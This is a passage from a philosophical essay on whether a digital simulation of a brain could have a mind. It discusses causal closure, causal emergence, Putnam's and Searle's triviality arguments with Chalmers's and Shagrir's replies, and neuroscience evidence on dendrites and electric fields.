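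In a simple model of a gas, a container has two chambers and 40 molecules. At each step, one randomly chosen molecule changes chambers with probability 0.5. If the left chamber holds 10 molecules, it loses one with probability 0.5 × 10/40 = 0.125 and gains one with probability 0.5 × 30/40 = 0.375. These probabilities are the same whichever 10 molecules are in the left chamber, so the number there forms a closed level.

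Rosas and colleagues find another closed level in the Hopfield network, a standard model of memory made of simplified neurons that are either on or off. The network stores patterns in the strengths of its connections. Each neuron's chance of being on at the next step depends only on how closely the network's current activity matches each stored pattern. Two different sets of active neurons therefore have the same effect if they have the same match scores. Real neurons are far more complicated, and whether a brain has any closed level is a question for neuroscience.

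Rosas and colleagues also define a weaker property, computational closure. For each level, they construct the smallest abstract machine that generates its pattern of behaviour. A level is computationally closed if its machine is a coarse-graining of the machine for the level below. Causal closure guarantees computational closure whenever each macrostate depends only on the present microstate, but the reverse doesn't hold.

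Consider a system with four states. States 1 and 2 form group A, and states 3 and 4 form group B. From 1 or 3, the system always moves to A, with equal chances of landing in 1 or 2. From 2 or 4, it always moves to B, with equal chances of landing in 3 or 4. If it starts in a random state, the sequence of groups looks just like a series of fair coin tosses. The smallest machine that generates such a series has one state. Because a one-state machine is a coarse-graining of any machine, the group level is computationally closed. Yet the current microstate always determines the next group. Functionalists should therefore ask for causal closure, since a level can meet the weaker condition of computational closure even when microscopic details determine everything that happens at that level.

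### Can a coarser level have more causal power?

In *When the map is better than the territory* (2016), the neuroscientist Erik Hoel makes the stronger claim that a macro description can capture a system's causal structure better than a complete micro description. He calls this causal emergence and compares the descriptions by their effective information. An experimenter puts the system in a state chosen at random, with all states equally likely, and observes the next state. Effective information is the average number of bits the next state provides about the chosen state.

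In one four-state system, each of the first three states leads to any of those three with probability 1/3, and the fourth always leads to itself. If an experimenter picks the starting state uniformly at random, the four possible next states are also equally likely, so there are 2 bits of uncertainty. Knowing the starting state reduces this to log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits if it was one of the first three and to zero if it was the fourth, which averages to 0.75 × 1.58 ≈ 1.19 bits. Effective information is the average reduction in uncertainty, 2 − 1.19 ≈ 0.81 bits.

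Grouping the first three states together leaves two macrostates, each of which always leads to itself. If the experimenter chooses between them with equal probability, the choice can be inferred with certainty from the next macrostate, so effective information is 1 bit. Coarse-graining has apparently added 0.19 bits. Hoel explains the gain as a trade between size and reliability. The macro description has fewer states, but it leaves out random movement within the group. An error-correcting code makes a similar trade when it sends fewer distinct messages over a noisy line so that each arrives intact.

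In *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)* (2017), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected that the gain comes from a change in the experiment, because choosing equally among microstates isn't the same as choosing equally among macrostates. In the four-state case, choosing equally among microstates gives the large group a probability of 3/4, and with those weights the macro description also has about 0.81 bits. If we instead choose each group half the time and divide the large group's half equally among its members, the micro description has 1 bit too.

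| How the experimenter chooses | Micro description | Macro description |
|---|---|---|
| Each microstate equally often | 0.81 bits | 0.81 bits |
| Each group equally often | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Hoel's gain comes from comparing the 0.81 in the first row with the 1 in the second. If both levels use the same experiment, knowing the microstate always gives at least as much information as knowing the macrostate, because you can work out the macrostate from the microstate. Aaronson accepts that high-level causes exist, such as an itch making him scratch his nose, and thinks reductionists have never needed to deny this.

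Hoel (2025), in *Causal Emergence 2.0*, agrees that a theory of emergence shouldn't depend on choosing all states equally often. He still recommends doing so at each level, since no one testing whether a switch controls a lamp would weight the switch's positions by the number of atoms involved. But his new theory starts from sufficiency and necessity. Sufficiency is the probability that an effect follows, given the cause. Necessity is 1 minus the probability that the effect occurs without that cause. He also uses generalised versions of these, which measure how predictable each state's effects are and how much effects differ between states.

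With those generalised measures, the four-state system scores about 0.41 at the micro level. The macro level scores 1 if the experimenter chooses the groups equally often, and about 0.81 with Aaronson's weights, so it still scores higher when his objection is taken into account. But the score is the information in bits divided by the most that a system with that number of states could carry. The micro level carries 0.81 bits out of a possible 2, and the macro level, with Aaronson's weights, carries 0.81 out of a possible 1. Hoel has shown that transitions between macrostates can be more reliable, which is useful to know about a system, but not that the macrostates have any information that the microstates lack.

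Hoel's revision also drops the idea that the best level excludes the others, so each level, from the finest to the coarsest, can make its own contribution to the system's causal workings. Functionalists can answer the argument from loss without this claim. They need only a closed level, at which the current macrostate predicts the next one as well as the current microstate does.

### Bits are almost closed

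Chip designers aim for closure at the level of bits, so inputs of 0.82 V and 0.97 V lead to the same next bit. The review *Emergence* (2025) gives software as an example, since changing a computer's software reliably controls the hardware whatever individual electrons do. Strictly, the software controls which group of physical states the hardware is in, not the exact state.

No physical chip is perfectly closed. Electrical noise can occasionally turn a 1 into a 0, especially when the voltage is near the edge of its permitted range. We can measure the failure by the largest difference that the exact physical state makes to the probability of the next bits. In the altered three-state system, this difference was 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Suppose, for illustration, that a chip makes an error once in 10¹⁸ steps when its voltages are well within range and once in 10¹⁵ steps when they are near the edge.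 The difference is then just under 10⁻¹⁵. Such errors add up at most in proportion to the number of steps, so after 10¹² steps, or about 17 minutes at one step per nanosecond, any probability calculated from the bits alone would be wrong by at most about 0.001.

*Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) extends the theory of causal abstraction to high-level models that are only approximately right. Under certain conditions, we can split an approximate abstraction into two steps, first replacing the real low-level model with a similar one and then abstracting exactly from that one. For a chip, the replacement would be an ideal chip that never misreads a voltage. The program describes the ideal chip exactly and the real one very closely.

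The closure of bits also holds only for the bits that registers hold at clock ticks, not for wires halfway through switching, and only within the chip's working range. If someone overheats the chip or holds a wire at 0.5 V, the bits no longer determine what happens next. Manufacturers publish these limits before anyone runs a program, so they don't seem to be the convenient choice of interventions that Beckers and Halpern warned about. A brain also stops following its usual rules if someone overheats it.

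Bits are still several steps away from a model neuron, but Rubenstein and colleagues prove that combining exact transformations gives another exact transformation. So if each step from voltages to bits, numbers and program variables preserves the effects of interventions, the whole chain does. But we have to include everything in the program that affects the model's next state. If a model neuron's firing depends partly on a random-number generator, the simulated voltages alone don't form a closed level, but they may when combined with the generator's state.

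In a working chip, a program's states include almost all the causes of the program's next state, so ignoring voltage differences too small to change a bit doesn't make the digital level causally incomplete. The program's states do omit some of the causes of the chip's exact voltages and temperature, as the argument from loss holds.

The corresponding question about the brain is harder to answer. If cooling brain tissue changes how its neurons fire, and a model has no variable for temperature, an experimenter could change the brain in a way that has no counterpart in the simulation. Changing the chip's temperature wouldn't provide one, because the chip is designed to compute the same thing at any temperature within its working range.

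### Closed levels without minds

Closure is too common to be a sign of a mind. A pocket calculator has a closed level, and so does the model gas. Any system has one if we put all its states into a single group, because the macrostate then never changes. Chandaria and colleagues describe a search for the coarsest grain that matters to consciousness, which therefore can't be a search for the coarsest closed level.

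Rosas and colleagues rule out some trivial cases by examining what computation a level performs. A level of pure noise is causally closed, but its smallest machine has only one state, so it computes nothing. Hoel argues that this kind of analysis is still incomplete, because closure doesn't measure what a level contributes. If each of eight states always leads to itself, sorting them into two groups of four gives a closed level, but the original states were already perfectly reliable, and the grouping adds nothing to the system's causal workings.

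A system can also have several closed levels at once. Rosas and colleagues describe a random walk through a network divided into communities of different sizes. The walker's current community is enough to predict its next one, and the size of the current community is enough to predict the next size. A computer running a brain model may likewise have closed levels of bits, numbers and model neurons. Closure doesn't determine which of them, if any, is the level of a mind. Integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness, has its own rule for choosing a level, but most functionalists reject the result.

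Closure also doesn't establish substrate independence. It shows that once a level exists, the details below it don't matter to its next state, but it doesn't show that every material can produce that level. Rosas and colleagues acknowledge that a system's microscopic causes determine which macro processes it can support, so some processes may be possible only in certain materials.

Kanai and Ma's earlier work defined a system's functional states by its behaviour. Two internal states counted as the same if they would lead to the same outputs for every possible series of future inputs. They find a further gap in this definition, which gives a network with feedback loops the same structure as an enormous table that lists the right output for every history of inputs. Their new definition also takes into account how changing each relevant internal part would affect the others, which can distinguish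 the network from the table. They then prove that if conscious properties depend only on this richer structure, any system that realises it, whether a brain or a simulation, has the same conscious properties. Biological naturalists reject the premise that conscious properties depend only on this structure.

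## Is the computation in the machine or in the eye of the user?

The argument from observer-dependence concerns how a grouping is chosen, while the closure test applies only once that choice has been made. If a physical system supports any grouping an observer likes, and each grouping yields a different computation, then no computation belongs to the system itself, and having a mind can't consist in performing a computation. Philosophers call this a triviality argument because it would make "this machine runs that program" true of everything.

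### Putnam's rock and Searle's wall

The philosopher Hilary Putnam gave the most detailed version of the argument that computation is in the eye of the user in 1988. He claimed to prove that every ordinary open system, meaning any object that its surroundings affect, implements every finite-state automaton. A finite-state automaton is an abstract machine with a limited number of states and a rule for which state follows which. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) presents the proof using a rock.

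The rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, because radiation from its surroundings keeps changing it. Let s1 to s7 be its states during the seven minutes after 12:00, and suppose an automaton alternates between A and B. If we define physical state a as "s1, s3, s5 or s7" and b as "s2, s4 or s6", the rock goes through a, b, a, b, a, b, a, matching the automaton's ABABABA, and the same method can match the rock's states to those of a traffic light.

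| Minute beginning | 12:00 | 12:01 | 12:02 | 12:03 | 12:04 | 12:05 | 12:06 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | s1 | s2 | s3 | s4 | s5 | s6 | s7 |
| Alternating automaton | A | B | A | B | A | B | A |
| Traffic light | Red | Green | Amber | Red | Green | Amber | Red |

John Searle made a similar claim in less detail, saying that under the right interpretation, the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar. If the right computation is enough for a mind, these arguments imply that rocks and walls have minds. Shagrir points out in *Computation, implementation, cognition* that each person would also have every possible mind, since a brain would implement every automaton too.

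The observer has to build these mappings after the fact, because nobody can say which physical states count as "red" until the rock has gone through them and someone has worked out what the traffic light would have done. *Refuting Searle’s wall, Putnam’s rock, and Johnson’s popcorn* illustrates this with a list of consecutive whole numbers. If we match step 1 of a program to the number 1, step 2 to the number 2 and so on, the list "implements" the program, but the mapping only lists steps that someone else has computed.

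Such a mapping is also useless for prediction. In *Computation in Context*, Curtis-Trudel gives the example of a robot in a maze. Whichever path the robot takes, it will have implemented some path-finding program that leads that way, so knowing that it implements a path-finding program doesn't tell us where it will turn next. He attributes this problem to the "simple mapping account", on which a system implements a computation whenever its states can be matched to the computation's states so that the transitions correspond, which means the rock only has to have enough states.

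### What the rock would have to do

Chalmers objects that Putnam's mapping covers only what the rock actually did, while implementation also depends on what a system would do in other circumstances. He doesn't rely on the objection that "s1, s3, s5 or s7" isn't a natural state of a rock, because he doubts that there is an objective line between natural and unnatural states that would rule out such mappings.

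The rock fails to implement the automaton for two reasons. First, if a cloud had covered the sun at 12:03, the rock would have cooled and might have entered a state that the mapping doesn't include, so the rock's state a doesn't reliably lead to its state b. Second, many automata have states that a particular run never reaches. If the rule says that C leads to D, the rock needs a state for C that would lead to a state for D, and Putnam's method doesn't supply one.

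Chalmers then repairs Putnam's argument by adding a clock, which goes through its states reliably whatever the outside conditions, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. Each dial position gives a separate reliable series of states, and an observer can map the unused series to automaton states that the actual run missed. Any system with a clock and a dial therefore implements every automaton that has no inputs. Chalmers concludes that such automata are too simple to describe a mind, since each one only goes through a fixed sequence of states until it starts to repeat.

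A system that takes inputs can go through different sequences of states depending on which inputs arrive. A locked turnstile opens after a coin and stays locked after a push, whereas a clock advances in the same way after either, so a clock alone can't implement a turnstile. But a device that also keeps a log of its inputs can. When the log reads "coin, push, push", an observer can work out that a turnstile would now be locked and map that log entry to "locked". Every possible history has its own entry, so the mapping holds even for inputs that never arrive. By this standard, a machine that only ever prints 0, once given a dial and a log, also implements a machine that tests whether numbers are prime but prints 0 whatever the answer.

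Chalmers's solution is the combinatorial-state automaton (CSA), in which each state is a list of parts, [S¹, S², …, Sⁿ]. A rule gives each part's next value from the current values of all the parts and the inputs. To implement a CSA, a system must have a separate physical region for each part, and every combination of values and inputs must cause each region to take the next value the rule specifies. A CSA with 30 two-valued parts has over a billion combinations, and the requirement covers all of them, including those that never occur.

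Two cells that swap values at every step show why a log no longer helps. If each cell logs only its own past and the first cell holds 0, its next physical state will be the same whether the second cell holds 0 or 1. But the rule requires the first cell's next value to differ between those cases, so no mapping from physical states to values works. For the cheat to work, each cell would also have to log the contents of every other cell. With three cells, each log would triple in length at every step and be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times longer after 100 steps. Chalmers calculates that a brain-scale cheat would outgrow the universe within a fraction of a second of the brain's life.

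This excludes Putnam's rock, Searle's wall and the brain recording. Chalmers admits that his conditions still aren't quite right. The giant logging machine remains logically possible, and he thinks it shouldn't count. He suggests requiring one uniform mechanism behind each transition, but leaves the details open. The requirement of separate regions may also be too strict, because computers with virtual memory move data around, so one variable occupies different places at different times. But he can't drop it entirely, because then any device that implements the corresponding partless automaton would implement the CSA too.

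*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes a result by Sutter and colleagues as, in effect, a stronger triviality argument than Putnam's. If an observer may translate a system's states in any way at all, the translated system can match the high-level model under every intervention the model defines. Interventions are therefore a weak test unless something restricts the translation, as Chalmers's requirement of separate regions does.

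### Connections that nobody uses

Chalmers's reply makes whether a system performs a computation depend partly on what would have happened in other circumstances, but an experience seems to depend only on what does happen. Campero and colleagues, who take this worry from the philosopher Colin Klein, think it remains even if counterfactual conditions settle what counts as computation.

Suppose a computer simulates someone listening to music, and one of its circuits would act only if a phone rang. No phone rings. If an engineer cuts the wire from that circuit, every event in the computer happens as before, but strictly speaking the computer no longer implements the same automaton. Chalmers mentions that Tim Maudlin used a case like this to argue against computational theories of mind, because it seems implausible that blocking an idle connection could change or remove an experience.

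In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) exploits the same gap. He argues that over a limited period every open system implements the trace of a program's run, meaning the series of states the program actually goes through. This claim is weaker than Putnam's, but it is enough for the triviality argument if experience depends only on that series.

A functionalist can accept that one idle wire makes no difference to what anyone feels, because many slightly different automata may share whatever coarser organisation experience requires. But the engineer could keep replacing parts with ones that do only what this particular run needs, until the machine was a recording. The functionalist then has to say that experience disappeared along the way, although every voltage stayed the same. One answer is that the run did change, because earlier states no longer caused later ones.

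This answer is reasonable, but it doesn't remove the oddity. On the interventionist account that functionalists use against Kim, whether one state causes another depends partly on what would have happened if the first state had been different.

### A gate that computes both AND and OR

Rocks are an easy case because few people think they compute, but a logic gate in an ordinary computer is harder. Suppose a gate has two inputs, and its output voltage is high only when both input voltages are high. If high voltage represents 1 and low represents 0, the gate computes AND, because its output is 1 only when both inputs are 1. If high represents 0 and low represents 1, the same gate computes OR, because its output is 1 when at least one input is 1.

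| Inputs | Output | If high means 1 | If high means 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, low | Low | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| Low, high | Low | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| High, low | Low | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| High, high | High | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |

Both readings hold for every combination of inputs, so Chalmers's conditions don't favour either. Swapping the labels throughout a computer would turn every AND into an OR and change every stored number. An eight-bit circuit that adds 2 and 3 to get 5 would instead take in 253 and 252 and give 250. But the first two columns of the table would stay the same. Whatever anyone calls the voltages, the output is high only when both inputs are high, and lowering either one lowers the output.

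Shagrir describes a gate with two readings that group its voltages differently, rather than just labeling the same groups differently. The gate distinguishes three ranges of voltage: low (under 2.5 V), middle (2.5 to 5 V) and high (over 5 V). Two high inputs give a high output, two low inputs give a low output, and any other pair gives a middle output. If we count only voltages over 5 V as 1, the gate computes AND. If we count everything over 2.5 V as 1, it computes OR. The first reading groups 3 V with 1 V, while the second groups it with 7 V, so relabeling the groups can't turn one reading into the other. Both groupings are closed, since the groups of the inputs always determine the group of the output.

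Shagrir combines this gate with another that computes AND on either reading. A chain that alternates the two performs AND, AND, AND, AND on one reading and AND, OR, AND, OR on the other. He argues that with enough of these gates, engineers could build a machine that implements two different, very complex automata at once. If implementing the right automaton is enough for a mind, the machine could have two minds, or two copies of one mind, one seeing a red ball and the other a blue one.

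Chalmers had accepted that one machine might have two minds, for example if it ran two sufficiently advanced AI programs at once. Shagrir thinks his own case is more damaging, because the extra minds would be deluded and would have no effects of their own. One might avoid these extra minds by tying the mind to the most detailed automaton, which here has three values and includes both of the others. Shagrir calls this ad hoc, since a person would then no longer have a mind if some of their neurons turned out to have three stable states instead of two.

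His example is a problem for the view that each machine performs only one computation, but it doesn't restore Putnam's conclusion that any physical system can be said to perform any computation. Suppose someone divides the voltages of the ordinary inverter described earlier at 0.9 V. Inputs of 0.10 V and 0.82 V then fall in the same group, but the first gives a high output and the second a low one. This grouping fails the closure test, and anyone who uses it to predict the circuit's behavior will get wrong answers.

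### Beethoven or the stock market

In *The Abstraction Fallacy*, Lerchner describes a device that steps through a fixed series of stable voltages. He says an observer could read the series as a melody, as the same melody backwards or as a stream of stock prices, and that nothing about the voltages favours one reading.

Reading the device's voltages as the melody backwards is harder than it looks. The melody in his diagram is Beethoven's Fifth Symphony, which opens with three notes of the same pitch and then a lower one. If the device uses one voltage for each pitch, the series begins x, x, x, y. Stock prices could fit this pattern, say 100, 100, 100 and 96. But those four notes backwards have the pattern y, x, x, x, which no renaming of the two voltages can produce. The observer would need a key that gives the same voltage different meanings at different moments, much like the key to Putnam's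 rock.

Ma and Kanai (2026) grant in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* that the choice between music and stock prices still depends entirely on the observer. But they argue that one series of voltages is not enough to identify a computation, because a working mechanism would go through other series if its inputs or internal states were different.

Suppose each voltage in Lerchner's device depends on the two before it. Forcing the third voltage to a new value would then change the fourth, and perhaps everything after it. If the device were playing back a stored list, the same change would leave the other voltages as they were. A musician who reads the voltages as notes and a stockbroker who reads them as prices would agree about whether the later voltages changed.

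### Accounts of what a machine computes

Gualtiero Piccinini's mechanistic account, which the melody example is meant to refute, identifies computation by how a mechanism works. A computing mechanism manipulates "digits", states that the mechanism itself treats differently, according to a rule that could apply in other materials. Ma and Kanai note that on this account the names 0 and 1 are arbitrary, but the way the mechanism processes voltages determines which ones count as the same digit.

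Shagrir's three-level gate supports Bishop and Nasuto's objection that the mechanism alone leaves the observer a choice. Piccinini would settle that choice by looking at what the gate is connected to, such as a keyboard and display or, in an animal, sensory receptors and muscle fibres. If 3 V is enough to move an arm, perhaps it belongs with the high voltages. Shagrir answers that the same problem arises with movement, since an arm might move slowly at 3 V and quickly at 7 V, and we could count slow movement as either movement or rest. If we instead insist on particular physical movements, a robot with metal arms could never perform the same computation, or have the same mind, as a person. And if the surroundings help determine whether there is a mind, the automaton alone is not enough for one.

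On a semantic account, which Curtis-Trudel attributes to Shagrir among others, what a system's states represent helps determine what it computes. On this account, the simple gate computes AND in a calculator where high voltages represent 1s. But this account is little help to someone who wants to explain minds by computation. Shagrir points out that functionalists have to pick out the right grouping without appealing to meaning, or their explanation will be circular.

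Curtis-Trudel prefers the view that what a machine computes depends on context, and compares computing with counting. In the logician Gottlob Frege's example, the same pile of playing cards is 52 if we count cards and one if we count packs. Neither answer is trivial once we know what to count. This view seems right for science and engineering, but whether a machine is in pain shouldn't depend on what someone chooses to ask about it.

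Ma and Kanai therefore set two conditions for a computational property to be a candidate for explaining consciousness. First, it must survive any renaming of the system's variables that leaves the dynamics unchanged, as a triangle stays a triangle when someone swaps the axes of the graph. The property "gives a high output only when both inputs are high" meets this condition, but "computes AND" does not.

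The second condition is that the property must depend on variables that constrain one another and show up in how the system responds to interventions. A bimetallic strip, which bends when heated, passes the first condition and responds reliably to heating, but it fails the second because, at the usual level of description, it has only one variable. A lookup table and a recording also fail the second condition. Ma and Kanai don't think passing both conditions makes a system conscious. A small Hopfield network passes both, and they don't consider it a plausible candidate for consciousness.

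They concede that scientists have to choose a system's boundary, its variables and the interventions to consider. They also anticipate the reply that choosing a set of interventions is already choosing an alphabet. They answer that a choice of variables or grain, unlike a label, can be wrong about a system, because it predicts effects that may fail to occur. The 0.9 V division is an example. But this answer doesn't always single out one choice. Both divisions of Shagrir's gate predict correctly, and Ma and Kanai admit that different criteria for choosing the grain may select different grains in the same system.

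### Does a functionalist need a unique computation?

An engineer building a calculator needs to know whether a gate will serve as AND or as OR, but a functionalist about consciousness needs only a causal organisation that stays the same under every labelling. The simple gate has one such organisation, which can be labelled AND or OR. Shagrir's gate has two, plus a finer one that includes both. All three exist whether or not anyone describes them, just as the pile of cards contains both 52 cards and one pack. The functionalist still has to say which organisations are accompanied by experience. If a single machine has more than one of these, it might have several minds, which is strange, but none of those minds would depend on an observer.

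Lerchner would probably answer that an organisation that stays the same when its states are relabelled is just physics. He already treats a circuit's stable states as a property of the hardware, and could say that functionalists who appeal to them have given up on computation. Ma and Kanai partly accept this. They allow that readers who reserve "computation" for interpreted symbols may regard theirs as a different view. But functionalists lose very little by giving up the word. If the right causal organisation is enough for experience, then a digital machine that has it is conscious, whatever we call the organisation. Lerchner's argument that symbols require a mapmaker doesn't apply to this organisation, because it doesn't need symbols.

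Lerchner could also say that an organisation considered apart from its material is an abstraction, and so exists only in a mind. But he thinks an organism's metabolism filters its surroundings into discrete states directly, without an outside interpreter or an inner decoder to make the choice. It is hard to see why a metabolism can do this and an amplifying circuit can't. He answers that the organism is a living, experiencing subject and the circuit is not. That may be true, but it is a claim about what experience requires, and the ambiguity of voltages doesn't support it.

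## Does the brain have a level at which fine detail can be ignored?

Engineers design chips to be almost closed at the level of bits. Nobody designed the brain, so only experiments can show whether it has a level that is closed in the same way. A simulation can copy a mind at a coarse grain only if such a level exists, at least approximately.

### What a practical simulation needs

Euan McLean's *Is the mind a program?* (2024) distinguishes two versions of computational functionalism. According to the theoretical version, a sufficiently accurate simulation of a brain would be conscious, however much computing it took. According to the practical version, a computer that fits on Earth could simulate a brain at some coarse grain, in real time, and have the same conscious experience as that brain. McLean thinks the practical version is probably wrong.

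He assumes that the physical state of a brain fixes every detail of the person's experience. A practical simulation then needs a description of the brain that meets three conditions:

- it is simple enough for the computer to run;
- it is closed;
- it contains enough to work out, in principle, what the person is experiencing.

McLean accepts that a description can meet each condition more or less well. But improving closure usually means adding detail, which makes the description less simple.

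He starts from the neuron doctrine, the idea that the mind depends only on patterns of firing. A neuron fires by sending a brief electrical pulse, or spike, to other neurons, mostly across junctions called synapses. If anything besides earlier spikes and the wiring affects the next spikes, a model built only from spikes and wiring is incomplete. That alone wouldn't refute the practical version, since a modeller might be able to add what is missing with a reasonable amount of computation. Refuting the theoretical version would take a mechanism that no digital computer could track, however powerful.

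### Would evolution separate software from hardware?

McLean gives reasons to doubt that evolution produced a level at which the brain's fine detail can be ignored. Computers keep programs separate from hardware so that the same program can run on different machines, but a brain only ever runs one mind. McLean doesn't count learning as new software, since a web browser is the same program whichever site it shows. Keeping software separate also uses more energy. He says that neuromorphic computers, whose hardware fits their software more closely, can be 10,000 times as energy-efficient as ordinary processors.

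McLean's remaining reason is that evolution builds new mechanisms out of whatever is already there, which the philosopher William Wimsatt calls generative entrenchment. McLean compares the result to the work of a hurried programmer who adds a feature by inserting lines all over the existing code. After many such changes, nobody can alter one part without affecting the others.

These are good reasons to think that evolution didn't make minds portable, but a system can have a closed level without being portable. The chip in a pocket calculator may only ever run one program, and its bits are still almost perfectly closed. Evolution also favoured brains in which some details are irrelevant. An animal has to recognise a predator on hot and cold days, and whether it is hungry or has just eaten. If recognition depended on the exact chemistry of every synapse, it would often fail. So the evolutionary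 argument should lower our confidence that the brain has a neat software level, but it doesn't show how far from closed any particular level is.

### Dendrites

In the simplest models, a neuron adds up its inputs, slowly leaks charge and fires when its voltage crosses a threshold. Real neurons receive thousands of inputs on branches called dendrites, where these inputs can interact before they reach the cell body. NMDA receptors, for example, pass more current when the voltage around them is already raised, so several inputs close together can have more effect than the same inputs spread out.

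Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, measured how complex a neuron's response to its inputs is. They fed random input spikes to a detailed computer model of a neuron from layer 5 of a rat's cortex and recorded its output. They then trained artificial neural networks to predict whether the model neuron would fire in each millisecond, using only the recent input spikes. They did the same with simpler cells.

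| Simulated cell | Network that imitated it well | Score for predicting spikes |
|---|---|---|
| Cell that only adds, leaks and fires | One hidden unit | 0.997 |
| Layer 5 cell without NMDA receptors | One hidden layer of 128 units | 0.991 |
| Layer 5 cell with NMDA receptors | Seven layers of 128 channels each | 0.991 |

The score is the probability that the network rates a random millisecond with a spike above a random millisecond without one. Because spikes are rare, a network can score near 1 and still make many errors. If a cell fires once a second and the network wrongly flags 0.2% of the silent milliseconds, it reports about two false spikes for every real one. The match is good, but far less reliable than a chip.

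ELSC's *In the Spotlight*, from the authors' research centre in Jerusalem, estimates that one cortical neuron is equivalent to 600 to 900 simple units. Human neurons may be even more complicated. Shapira, Aizenbud and colleagues (2025), in *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*, report that networks of several depths were all worse at imitating a model of a human layer 2/3 neuron than at imitating a rat one. The human model could also produce about 25 separate NMDA-driven events in its dendrites at once, compared with 14 in the rat model. And some human dendrites respond to either of two inputs but not to both together, an operation that a single adding unit can't perform.

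How much of this detail matters depends on how finely the neuron's output is measured. According to *Dendrites and Efficiency*, Poirazi and Mel found in 2003 that a two-layer network could predict a similar neuron's output, but that line of work predicted firing rates averaged over time, not the timing of each spike to the millisecond. In *Global and Multiplexed Dendritic Computations under In Vivo-like Conditions*, Ujfalussy, Makara and colleagues (2018) adjusted a detailed model of a layer 2/3 neuron until its dendrites behaved like those recorded in living animals, and gave it over 800 fluctuating inputs. A similarly simple model, which added up the inputs and applied a single non-linear step, predicted the voltage in the cell body with over 90% accuracy.

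The same experiment shows why it is risky to guess which details matter. Changing the balance between two kinds of receptor made a large difference when the experimenters stimulated a few synapses in a regular sequence, but very little under lifelike input. Changing how quickly NMDA receptors stop responding after repeated use made no difference in the simple test but a large one under lifelike input.

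It is still uncertain whether brains use all this dendritic capacity, but there is some evidence that they do. *Local processors*, a review of research on dendrites, describes experiments in living animals in which inputs related to a task were clustered on individual branches after learning.

Dendrites therefore rule out modeling a neuron as a simple adding device, but they don't rule out modeling it at the level of spikes, because the seven-layer network received only spikes and predicted the next ones fairly well. A dendrite's state affects what the cell does next, but the spikes it recently received largely determine that state. A spike-level model needs more complicated rules and a short memory, but not a separate record of every dendrite's physics.

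Dendrites don't seem to make simulation impractical either. Beniaguev and colleagues describe seven layers as an upper bound, since a smaller network might do as well. *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (2023) supports this with a model that has built-in slow memory and matched the same kind of layer 5 cell using a few thousand parameters instead of millions. If a computer used 5,000 parameters once per millisecond for each of the brain's roughly 86 billion neurons, it would need about 4 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, which is within the range of the largest supercomputers. *Learning Hybrid Biophysical Neuron Models with Neural ODEs* (2026) replaced all the dendrites of a detailed hippocampal neuron with a small learned network, closely matched its voltage and ran up to 10 times faster. *Capturing Membrane Dynamics and Spike Timing of Human Neurons at Scale* (2026) uses one learned model for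 all the modelled neurons of a given human cell type, so modellers may not have to build a new model for every cell.

Besides running the model, someone has to find the right settings for each neuron. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* warns that a wiring diagram alone is not enough to explain what a circuit does. The evidence is also incomplete, because most of these networks imitate detailed computer models of neurons, which include dendrites and ion channels but leave out much of the brain's chemistry. Their success shows that modellers can compress dendritic detail, but it can't rule out other influences on the spikes.

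### Electric fields

Neurons sit in salty fluid, and their currents create electric fields that slightly change the voltage across the membranes of nearby cells. Neuroscientists call this ephaptic coupling. It works without synapses, so a wiring diagram doesn't include it.

For decades most neuroscientists thought the effect was unimportant, partly because Karl Lashley and colleagues found no loss of vision in monkeys after putting gold foil and pins into their visual cortex to disrupt its fields. Hunt and MacIver, who are sympathetic to the theory that consciousness resides in electromagnetic fields, reply in *A historical review of ephaptic field research* (2026) that local fields run all through the tissue, so the metal wouldn't have removed them. They credit Anastassiou and colleagues, among others, with showing that fields of natural strength affect when neurons fire.

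That experiment, published in 2011, used slices of rat cortex in which drugs had silenced the synapses, so that only the field could influence a cell. The team placed up to 12 electrodes in and around neurons and applied weak oscillating fields. The fields changed the membrane voltage by less than 0.5 millivolts, while a resting neuron's voltage has to rise by about 25 millivolts for it to fire. The fields caused no extra spikes, but when a steady current was already making the neurons fire, they shifted the timing of the spikes. If a neuron's voltage takes 100 milliseconds to rise the last 10 millivolts to threshold, a push of 0.5 millivolts makes the neuron fire about 5 milliseconds early.

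The effect was statistical and fairly small. Alignment between spikes and field can be scored from 0, when the spikes fall evenly across the field's cycle, to 1, when they all fall at the same point. With fields oscillating once a second, alignment was 0.05 for the weakest field and 0.15 for the strongest. Faster fields had less effect. At 30 cycles a second, a clear effect required a field of 5.6 millivolts per millimetre, and natural fields are usually below 5. The best evidence is therefore for slow rhythms like those of deep sleep, and we should be careful about extending it to waking thought.

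Rebollo, Telenczuk and colleagues (2021), in *Modulation of intercolumnar synchronization by endogenous electric fields in cerebral cortex*, tested the electric fields that the tissue itself produces. They cut slices of visual cortex in two and left the halves touching, with no synapses between them. Each half generated slow waves. When they sped up or slowed the waves in one half, the other half's rhythm shifted in the same direction in 10 of 16 slices, after about 17 seconds on average. In those 10 slices, changes in the first half accounted for 42% of the variation in the second. Turning one half upside down removed the effect, as we would expect if the layered neurons act like tiny aligned batteries.

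*Extracellular stimulation and ephaptic coupling of neurons* (Jæger and Tveito, 2026) simulated two layer 5 neurons whose most excitable points were a thousandth of a millimetre apart. Rapid firing in one changed the spacing of the other's spikes by several milliseconds. But one neuron could make the other fire only when the fluid around them conducted 50 times less well than normal. The coupling is stronger in a few places in the brain. *Annihilation of action potentials induces electrical coupling between neurons* describes cells in the cerebellum whose endings wrap around a neighbour and inhibit it through the local electric field.

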